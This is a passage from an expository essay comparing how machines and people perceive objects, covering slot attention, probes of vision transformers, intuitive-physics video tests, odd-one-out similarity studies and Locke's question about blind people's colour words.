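People also occasionally fail to bind features to the right objects. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) mention Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but can't bind them correctly. They also mention that an image generator asked for a dog and a cat, one wearing sunglasses and the other a sun hat, may put both items on both animals.

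### Slots that compete for the image

One solution is to build separate containers for objects into the architecture. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a small set of *slots*, each a list of numbers that can describe any object in the picture. The method works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a list of features for each location, including its position.
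2. Each slot starts with random values drawn from the same learned distribution, so no slot is reserved for cups or for the left side of the picture.
3. The network calculates a score for every combination of a slot and a location, which is higher the better they fit.
4. For each location, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.
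5. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features at all locations, using its shares as weights, and updates its values.
6. The network repeats steps 3 to 5, three times in all during training.

The fourth step makes the slots compete. Suppose a picture has only three locations and the network has two slots:

| Location | Score with slot A | Score with slot B | A's share | B's share | Weight in A's average | Weight in B's average |
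|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim of cup | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Handle of cup | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Table | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

A's three shares add up to 1.73, so dividing each by 1.73 gives the weights for its average. About 93% of that average comes from the cup, so A fits the cup even better in the next round. If B's score for the rim rose from 0 to 2, A's share of the rim would fall to 0.5 even though A's own score hadn't changed. Ordinary attention makes the weights add up to 1 across locations instead. A's weights don't depend on B in that case, so both slots could describe the cup and leave out the table.

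The network is trained without labels for the objects. A decoder draws a separate image and mask from each slot and combines them, and training reduces the difference between the combined image and the original. Locatello and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They scored how well the method grouped pixels, leaving out the background, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The method scored 98.8% on scenes of up to six shaded solids, and 98.5% when the pictures were grey. It scored 69.4% on flat white shapes against black, where neither colour nor shading separates overlapping shapes.

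Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which are common in photographs. A network that has to reproduce pixels can reduce its error by giving one slot to a patterned curtain's dark stripes and another to its light ones. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features and lacking information about what things are. Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the number of slots in advance, though one street may contain three objects and another three hundred. *MetaSlot* (2025) addresses this problem.

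Later methods changed what the network has to predict. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several of them. SAVi predicts the movement of each part of a video, and SAVi++ predicts depth. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features that DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, computes from the image. Two stripes on a curtain have different pixels but probably similar DINO features, so a network trained this way is less likely to separate them. Much of DINOSAUR's ability to find objects may therefore come from DINO.

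### Objects in networks without slots

Li and colleagues tested this directly. They took the activations that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, produced for small patches of everyday photographs, and trained a *probe* to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object. A probe is a small classifier that learns from a network's activations without changing the network. For patches with activations *x* and *y*, it calculated

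P(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned numbers that reduce each patch's activations to a shorter list. The probe multiplies the two lists item by item, adds the products and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The correct answers came from outlines drawn by people.

The probe correctly judged whether two patches came from the same object for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The probe therefore made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than that baseline. A probe that first assigned each patch to a category, such as car or chair, and then compared the categories did worse, so the network carried some information about which individual object a patch belonged to.

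Training mattered more than architecture. The same kind of probe reached 84.2% on a vision transformer trained with category labels and 82.9% on CLIP, which learned from captions, but only 76.3% on a vision transformer trained to fill in missing pixels. In a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the individual cars best, and its later layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

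A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore took the part of each patch's activations that the probe relied on, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and retrained the final stage that draws outlines. The overlap with the correct outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network's error on its original training goal rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This is good evidence that the shuffled part matters to the network, but weaker evidence that the results worsened because grouping was disrupted, since the same part may also carry other information. The researchers do not claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

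*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found a large effect of distance that the overall accuracy does not show. For patches of the same object in one set of photographs, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.69 for close neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. The probe did group a mug's handle with the rest of the mug, but it was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to confuse two objects of the same category than two of different categories.

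Singal acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But cohesion applies to a whole object whatever its size, to a bus as much as to a cup. The network seems to group patches by both nearness and category, which usually agree with human outlines but aren't what makes something an object.

### Hidden and solid objects in video

Photographs can't show whether a system predicts that an object will stay in one piece, won't pass through other objects and will still exist when hidden behind a screen. Researchers test video models for these predictions much as psychologists test infants, by comparing responses to a possible event and an impossible one.

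Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting its own representation of missing parts of a video. They measured "surprise" as the distance between the representation the network predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames. Surprise was higher for the physically impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys test, on which V-JEPA did at least as well as people. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, where chance is 50%. V-JEPA beat untrained networks on object permanence in all three tests, but did not significantly beat them on solidity in either of the two that included it.

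Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn such expectations from video without built-in knowledge of objects. This bears on an old dispute about infants. Piaget thought that children gradually construct the concept of an object by acting on things, while others think that children are born with principles about objects. The conclusion doesn't settle how infants come to have these expectations. It also depends on whether high surprise shows that the system has such expectations.

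Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball either rolls straight on or changes course, with or without a brick in its way. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so neither the ball's path nor the brick alone reveals the answer. The table gives the percentage correct, with separate figures for fixed and moving cameras:

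| | All main videos | Held-out videos | Permanence, fixed / moving | Solidity, fixed / moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | 100 / 99.3 | 96.2 / 95.2 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 63.5 / 67.7 | 50.0 / 52.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 59.6 / 57.4 | 46.2 / 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 64.4 / 58.8 | 55.8 / 56.4 |

If anything, the comparison favours the models, because their scores outside the held-out set are the best of several runs. Google has since released several successors to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model, so its score doesn't show how well current multimodal models would do.

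A simpler method scored much higher. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used networks trained only on still images. Each frame of a video is a point in activation space, so the video is a path, and impossible events tend to make the path jump or bend. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) is straight, while one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees. With four networks combined, the method picked out the impossible video in 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs. This is easier than the task people had, which was to judge each video by itself.

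Internò and colleagues do not claim that these networks represent physics, and their comparison with brain recordings suggests why. In one test, a single object went behind a screen and two came out. While the object was hidden, a brain signal that reflects how many objects a person is keeping in mind stayed high, but the network's signal dropped to nearly zero. Both signals rose when the extra object appeared. The method can therefore detect an odd reappearance without keeping track of anything behind the screen.

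Studies that train a probe to recognise impossible events give mixed results. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on video generators and other video networks scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for its best probe, which used V-JEPA 2. The score was about 24 points lower with the frames in random order. Some simpler probes in that study scored only 35%, so guessing may not give 50% on its test, and the two papers' scores may not be comparable.

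Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated solidity from motion. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was as follows:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
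| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error depended on whether the ball stopped, regardless of whether anything was there to stop it. A test that used only openings would have made V-JEPA 2 appear to understand support. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only at the time and place of the violation, which would exclude much irrelevant error. But this would not obviously help here, because the ball's motion occurs at that same time and place.

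Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested persistence without relying on surprise. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and compared the network's prediction for the hidden area with its representations of the scene with and without the ball. One version's prediction was closer to the representation with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment of hiding, but in 0% about a quarter of a second later. For a stationary ball, the average was 41%. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in the network's original training, the same version's predictions for the moving ball stayed closer to the representation with the ball for about a second. By comparison, five-month-old infants expect a hidden object to stay where it was.

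After just 3,000 steps of further training on computer-generated scenes of balls in boxes, V-JEPA 2 predicted the ball inside a closed box in all the test scenes, up from 5%. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without any boxes also raised the score, but didn't lead the model to predict the hidden ball. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model represents hidden objects, and an architecture may be able to represent them even if a model built on it scores low.

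### Objects from depth or motion

In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) argues that people find objects relatively late in visual processing, after working out the three-dimensional arrangement of surfaces and how they move. An ordinary camera image contains neither directly, but lidar measures the arrangement of surfaces and an event camera registers changes that mostly come from motion, so each of these sensors does part of this processing.

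With lidar, a simple program can find candidate objects by linking any two points less than 30 centimetres apart and treating each connected group as one object. A grey cup two metres in front of a grey wall may be hard to separate from it in a photograph, but the gap separates them in the point cloud. The rule fails where objects touch. It joins two people holding hands, and it joins a cup to its table unless the program first removes the flat surface. The rule can also fail at long distances. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their points on a surface facing the scanner are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres but 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a car at that distance breaks up into separate points.

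A lamp post in front of a car splits the car into two groups of points in a lidar scan, much like the rod behind the block. Comparing successive scans can rejoin them. If the front and back of the car stay 3 metres apart as both move past the post, they are moving rigidly together, which is the cue infants use. Many lidar systems for self-driving cars instead learn from boxes that people drew around cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so people have partly chosen what these systems treat as objects.

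An event camera makes grouping by motion easier. Suppose one edge triggers events at pixels 10, 12 and 14 at 0, 1 and 2 milliseconds, and another triggers events at pixels 30, 29 and 28 at the same times. Subtracting 2 pixels per millisecond puts all the first edge's events at pixel 10, and adding 1 pixel per millisecond puts all the second edge's events at pixel 30. A program can search for speeds that line up events like this and treat events with the same speed as one thing. It then puts a parked car and the road in a single group, because their motion is the same.

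What a machine counts as an object can depend on its sensor. A shadow moving across the floor triggers an event camera much as a rolling ball does, but lidar supplies its own light and barely detects the shadow. Van de Walle (1998) points out that shadows break three of the principles that guide infants' perception of objects, including continuity, yet infants seem to extend some of their expectations about objects to shadows. A machine that mistook a shadow for an object because it used an event camera would therefore make an error somewhat like the infants', and one with lidar would avoid that error only because lidar barely detects the shadow.

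### Surfaces, parts or tracks

Even a machine that responds to exactly the right scenes might not divide them into objects. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem for translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are always present together. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

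Comparing similarities doesn't help much either. A system that represents rabbit parts could put a photograph of a rabbit close to one of a hare and far from one of a ladder, just as a system that represents rabbits does. Tests that change what happens to the thing are more useful:

| If the system's units are | It should |
|---|---|
| Visible surfaces | Treat the two ends of the moving rod as two things, and count a new thing when a cup turns to show its other side |
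| Parts | Count a cup and its handle as two things, and expect nothing in particular of one when the other moves |
| Tracks of visible motion | Expect nothing behind a screen, and treat a ball and a shadow alike when they reach a wall |
| Objects | Join the ends of the rod, expect the handle to bring the cup along, expect the hidden ball to remain, and expect the wall to stop the ball but not the shadow |

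Another test is whether a machine infers two objects from a gap in a path. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) explain that if something disappears behind one screen and something just like it emerges from behind another, without crossing the space between, continuity requires two objects. A system that merely links similar-looking patches would count one. Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues tested cohesion by checking whether 10- and 12-month-olds could still keep track of a quantity of objects after one split in two. A machine could be tested the same way.

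Quine would not have accepted such tests as decisive. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but the words translated as "the same" might mean "part of the same animal". Similarly, a system whose units are parts could have learned which parts move together, and would then pass the test with the handle. But researchers can also alter a machine's internal states, as Li and colleagues did. If changing one state moved the predicted positions of the handle, the rim and the hidden far side of the cup together, a single representation of the cup would be the simpler explanation, though not the only possible one.

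In these tests, V-JEPA 2 as released behaves more like a system that follows visible motion than one that represents lasting objects. It usually lost track of the moving ball soon after the ball went out of sight, and its surprise scores could not be used to tell whether a platform was solid. The version trained with boxes comes closer to representing objects that persist out of sight, but it was trained with only that one kind of hiding place. A fair next test would be to hide the ball under a cloth.

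## Do machines find the same things alike as people do?

A machine that can tell a lizard, a dog and a lettuce apart could still represent the lizard as more similar to the lettuce than to the dog, because the lizard and the lettuce are both green. Psychologists have collected millions of human judgments about which objects are alike. Researchers can give machines the same task, then compare how often machines and people agree and which properties each relies on.

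### Choosing the odd one out

Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, including animals, food, furniture and vehicles. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three of these objects and chooses the one least like the other two, which then count as the most similar pair. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* contains 4.70 million such judgments, which 12,340 people made online. The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them.

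A program turns the choices into a similarity space. It starts by giving every object a random weight on each of a set of dimensions. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds the products. The softmax function turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities, and the program adjusts the weights to make people's choices more probable. No weight can be negative, and the program pushes weights towards zero, so each object ends up with weight on only a few dimensions.

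Suppose that the program has found two dimensions, with these weights:

| | Dimension 1 (animal) | Dimension 2 (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lettuce | 0 | 1 |

The similarity is 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 for the lizard and the dog, 0.5 for the lizard and the lettuce, and 0 for the dog and the lettuce. Raising *e* to these powers gives 9.49, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 12.14. The predicted probability that a person pairs the lizard with the dog, and so picks the lettuce as the odd one out, is 9.49/12.14, or 78%. The dog has a 14% chance of being the odd one out, and the lizard 8%.

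Deleting a dimension shows how much the choice depends on it. Without the first dimension, the probability of choosing the lettuce falls from 78% to 27%. Without the second, it rises slightly, to 83%. The prediction therefore depends mainly on the lizard and the dog both being animals.

Researchers name the program's dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest weights on each one and deciding what those objects have in common. The human judgments yielded 66 dimensions, with labels such as "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "tubular". The number depends on the method. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) estimates that 30 dimensions explain over 95% of the variance in the human space, so the 66 are a convenient description and probably not a count of separate parts of the mind.

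People often disagree about a triplet, so even a perfect model could predict only about two-thirds of individual choices. Guessing would predict one-third.

### What image networks rely on

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues simulated an odd-one-out task with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They recorded its activations for 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. In each of 20 million triplets, they paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. The simulated choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from human choices analyzed by the same method.

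Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness and greenness. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one mostly reflected how things look or what they are. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions. This bias is broader than the texture bias of older classifiers, since roundness also counts as appearance.

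Dimensions with the same name often differed in detail. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave an overall correlation of 0.55 between the network's similarities and people's, but an overall correlation doesn't show where they differ. When Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions one by one, the best pair had a correlation of 0.80 and the others were progressively lower. Some animals had high weights on the human animal dimension but very low weights on the network's, where cages and mesh had high weights. Perhaps the network had learned that wire mesh often appears in photographs of animals.

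The deletion test showed that people and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions. For example, given a lizard, a frog and a fire engine, a person might exclude the fire engine because the other two are animals, while a network might exclude it because the other two are green. If a dog replaced the frog, the person would still exclude the fire engine, but the network might choose differently.

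The comparison favours finding semantic dimensions in people, because a person can use everything they know about lizards, while the network's choices come straight from the activations it uses to classify pictures. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely mainly on appearance when they first recognise an object. But people don't seem to need prompting to judge by meaning. When the researchers asked one group to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole image, the two groups' choices agreed about as well as choices within the first group. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also found that people's similarity judgments in vision and language share a structure that doesn't depend on simple visual similarity. A task that measures this structure is therefore harder for an image classifier than for a language model.

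### Choices by language and multimodal models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the 4.7 million human triplets to two models that could answer in words. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the names of the objects with short definitions. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices:

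| | GPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (pictures) | People (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's own choices predicted by its dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
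| Dimensions needed to explain most choices about an object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The first two rows measure how orderly each system's choices were, not how well they agreed with people's. The third row shows that GPT-3.5's dimensions separated categories such as animals and vehicles better than the dimensions of the model that saw the pictures.

GPT-3.5 differed from people roughly as its input would suggest. It had no dimensions for colour or shape, but it divided some categories more finely than people did, separating livestock from wild animals and hot drinks from frozen treats. Gemini Pro Vision had dimensions for roundness, graininess and scenes with many small things, but none specifically for red or black, although it received colour pictures.

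A system may represent a property even if it has no dimension for it. GPT-3.5 received a general definition of each object, which need not mention the colour of the one in the photograph. Language models agreed better with people when Du and colleagues supplied descriptions of the particular images. A model might also represent the fact that fire engines are red but not use it when asked which of three things is least like the others. Similarly, Du and colleagues note that people can tell vegetables from nuts despite having no separate dimension for vegetables.

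### Input or training goal?

The image classifier gave more weight to appearance than people did, and GPT-3.5 gave less. This fits the difference in their inputs, but the models also differed in architecture, training goal and how researchers obtained their choices. Gemini Pro Vision's missing colours show that having the right input isn't enough to produce a match with people.

One possible reason is the text paired with the pictures in training. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the researcher Storrs describes vision-language models that have trouble with simple visual tasks, such as separating two overlapping shapes. Storrs suggests that the captions these models learn from often name objects but less often give the exact shape, size and position of lines. This explains poor perception of shape better than it explains the missing colours,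 because captions often mention that a car is red.

Comparing networks that all receive photographs holds the type of sensor constant. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that architecture and size had almost no effect on agreement with human similarity judgments, while the training data and training goal mattered much more. The networks represented animals and food well, but not royal and sports-related objects. Since a crown is no harder to photograph than a cat, the camera probably doesn't explain this difference.

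In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Human raters couldn't interpret 78% of the dimensions that recurred least. They labelled 80% of those that recurred most as reflecting what things are, alone or together with how they look. Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (*r* = 0.76).

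Among networks trained on the same photographs with the same architecture but for different tasks, those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks involving three-dimensional structure and then those trained on flat-image tasks. Akbarinia found the same order for human-like colour categories. But across all 162 models, no single choice of architecture, data or training goal explained the differences. Unshared dimensions also affected a model's similarities about as much as shared ones, so these results are compatible with the visual bias that the 2025 study found.

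How closely a model matches people can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, on 48 objects by two methods. Similarities calculated from the activations of its image-processing part had a correlation of 0.42 with people's, while those derived from its answers had a correlation of 0.70. Both methods used the same images, but the answers also drew on the model's language processing. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.51. Researchers who compare one model's activations with another's answers could therefore easily mistake an effect of the method for an effect of the sensor.

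Agreement about materials seems lower. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* gave triplets of materials to people and to GPT-4o, which could process images. The model and the people made the same choice 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It is hard to tell how poor this result is without knowing how often people agreed with one another. But a model that relies on object names should do worse on materials, because familiar names such as "dog" or "bicycle" are less help there.

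Most of the divergence between models and people in these studies seems to come from which differences in the input a model uses, not from the sensor. To isolate the sensor's effect better, researchers could train the same architecture on the same task, for example once with camera images and once with laser scans, and compare each network's odd-one-out choices with people's.

### Retraining towards human similarity

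If much of the difference lies in how models use their input, further training should reduce it without a new sensor. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried this in four steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its activations so that the resulting similarities predicted the THINGS judgments, including how divided people were. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices, when the most possible was 66.7%.
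2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups, and made new triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another.
3. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible choice in these triplets.
4. They trained other vision models to reproduce the probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

They then collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people at three levels. The broad triplets compared things from very different categories, the fine ones compared things within a category, and the boundary ones tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people did:

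| Triplets | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | One person, compared with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model can score above the human figure because individuals sometimes have unusual opinions, while a model trained on many people's judgments can learn the typical answer. The original models were already good at category boundaries and worst at broad relations, such as the one between a dog and a fish, which look different but are both animals. Two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models, but did worse than the retrained ones.

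Retraining also made the models more likely to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

In one of the original models, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, they were closer to other animals. Whether this counts as a new concept of a lizard depends on which step caused the change, because a linear transformation can rearrange similarities without adding any information. Suppose a network's weights for animal and green are (0.5, 1.5) for a lizard, (0.5, 0) for a dog and (0, 1.5) for a lettuce. The lizard's similarity is 2.25 to the lettuce and 0.25 to the dog. Multiplying every animal weight by 3 and dividing every green weight by 3 swaps the two similarities, but doesn't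 change what the network can distinguish.

The fourth step goes further, because it changes the models' weights and affects tasks other than judging similarity. Retraining improved performance in 32 of 40 cases where models had to learn categories from a single labelled picture of each. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that nine models retrained towards human similarity judgments became better at predicting the activity of cells in the monkey visual cortex, although those judgments included no data on that activity. These results suggest that retraining changes how a model generalises, which is part of what a concept does. But the model still receives the same pixels, and these tests don't show whether it now ignores the same differences between images as people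 do.

### Newer multimodal models

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba, on 453,642 human choices. The highest possible accuracy was about 68.7%:

| Qwen3-VL, size in parameters | Immediate answer | Reasoning step by step | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
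| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Asking the largest model to reason before answering raised its agreement with people by 18 percentage points without changing its weights. Testing only immediate answers can therefore greatly underestimate how well a model's choices can match people's. The models in the table are small compared with the strongest current ones, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest models would match people.

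For the retraining, E and colleagues used the deletion test to find the dimension behind each human choice. A language model then wrote a justification based on that dimension, and the researchers trained Qwen3-VL to produce the justification and then the choice. Merely naming the dimension in the prompt lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%, although Du and colleagues had expected such hints to help.

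E and colleagues argue that their method teaches models why people choose as they do. The evidence for this is limited, because a model can learn to write a human-sounding reason and still choose on other grounds. They also report that the retrained models' activations became more similar to human brain activity. But their brain maps set every decrease to nearly zero, so the maps can show only improvements. Applying the deletion test to the retrained model's own choices would check its reasons more directly.

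### High scores for the wrong reasons

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that even a very high RSA score doesn't show that two systems use the same features. For example, one system might represent only how light reflects off a surface, and another only overall shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. The two systems would therefore have similar patterns of distances between these objects, even though they represent different features.

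In an extreme case, Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG-16 network normally on photographs from ten categories and a second on the same photographs with one pixel altered. The altered pixel's position indicated the category, and the pixels were close together for categories that the normal network represented as similar. The second network classified pictures with the pixel perfectly but did little better than chance without it, so it had learned almost nothing about what the objects looked like. On pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was nearly as high as the score between two normal networks.

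When this was repeated with recordings from the monkey visual cortex, a network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network that had learned from ordinary photographs.

Dujmović and colleagues point out that ordinary pictures contain confounds similar to the hidden pixel, because categories come in hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, and probably in colour and texture too. This answers the reasonable objection that nobody compares people with networks that read a hidden pixel. RSA can also be defended on the grounds that it measures only the pattern of similarities and was never meant to identify features. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for a match in that pattern. Defending RSA this way means accepting that such a match doesn't show that people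 and networks use the same features.

The most direct control for confounded features is to change the pictures so that those features no longer vary together. In the pixel experiment, the RSA score fell sharply when the pixels were absent, or when their positions no longer followed the normal network's similarities. A second control removes the similarity already present in the input. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) applied this to centred kernel alignment, a measure related to RSA. After the correction, two random networks had a similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.72 between a trained network and a further-trained version. This correction wouldn't detect the confound in the pixel experiment, however, because the pixel contributes almost nothing to the similarity of the raw images.

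Comparing dimensions one by one is another safeguard, and it showed that VGG-16's apparent animal dimension reflected cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also altered the colour, shape or background of pictures, for instance by turning a white toilet black, and the network's dimensions mostly changed as expected. Mahner, Lam and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, a set of cluttered scenes photographed from unusual angles. The models ranked in much the same order as before (*ρ* = 0.81), so the result didn't depend on one tidy set of pictures.

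None of this removes confounds that hold in nearly all photographs, such as leaves being green. To test for those, people and machines would have to judge the same objects with such features altered. Suppose a machine pairs a green lizard with a lettuce, while people pair it with a dog. If painting the lizard red makes the machine stop choosing the lettuce, and people still choose the dog, the machine had been relying on colour.

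## What can people learn about a sense they lack?

People blind from birth can't detect colour, but they grow up among sighted people and learn to use the word "red". In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke argued that they can't have the idea of colour. A definition can convey a complex idea by listing simpler ones, but Locke thought the idea of red had no parts to list, so it could enter the mind only through the eyes. He described a blind man who had consulted books and friends about visible things and finally announced that he knew what scarlet was, saying it was like the sound of a trumpet.

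Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) explain in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, having already felt other shapes, but not its colour. He expected that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat this correctly and still think "yellow" referred to how marigolds feel. People born blind lack the experience of seeing yellow, but researchers can test whether they misunderstand the word as Locke expected.

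### Looking with the hands

Some early educational psychologists agreed with Locke. They called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the speaker, according to *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019). In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this view with studies of young blind children, including a girl known as Kelli.

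Landau and Gleitman, in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, compared a blind three-year-old with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When they told the children to touch a table, all of them tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards the table, while the blind girl kept her head still and felt all over its surfaces. Told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it. When told she could now look, she explored it with her hands. For her, "look" meant examining something with the main sense she used to learn about objects.

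She also knew that looking works differently for sighted people. She put an object in her mother's hand when asked to let her mother touch it, but usually held it up at a distance when asked to let her mother see it. She turned around to show the back of her trousers, and when told to stop her mother from seeing something, she blocked the view with her body.

To find out how she might have learned this, Landau and Gleitman analysed 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother. The mother used nearly all common verbs when an object was in or near the child's hand, so the situation couldn't distinguish "look" from "put" or "play", but the grammar could. For example, people say "Let's see if Granny's home" but not "Let's put if Granny's home". The recordings show that this information was available to the child, but not that she relied on it.

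Bedny and colleagues tested how far such knowledge extends in adults by asking 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs were in meaning. Each person judged about 2,000 pairs, which took six to eight hours. The researchers then compared both groups' ratings with those of a separate sighted group. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation with the separate group was 0.81 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted ones. For verbs of giving off light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones, faint light from strong light, and steady light from light that comes and goes.

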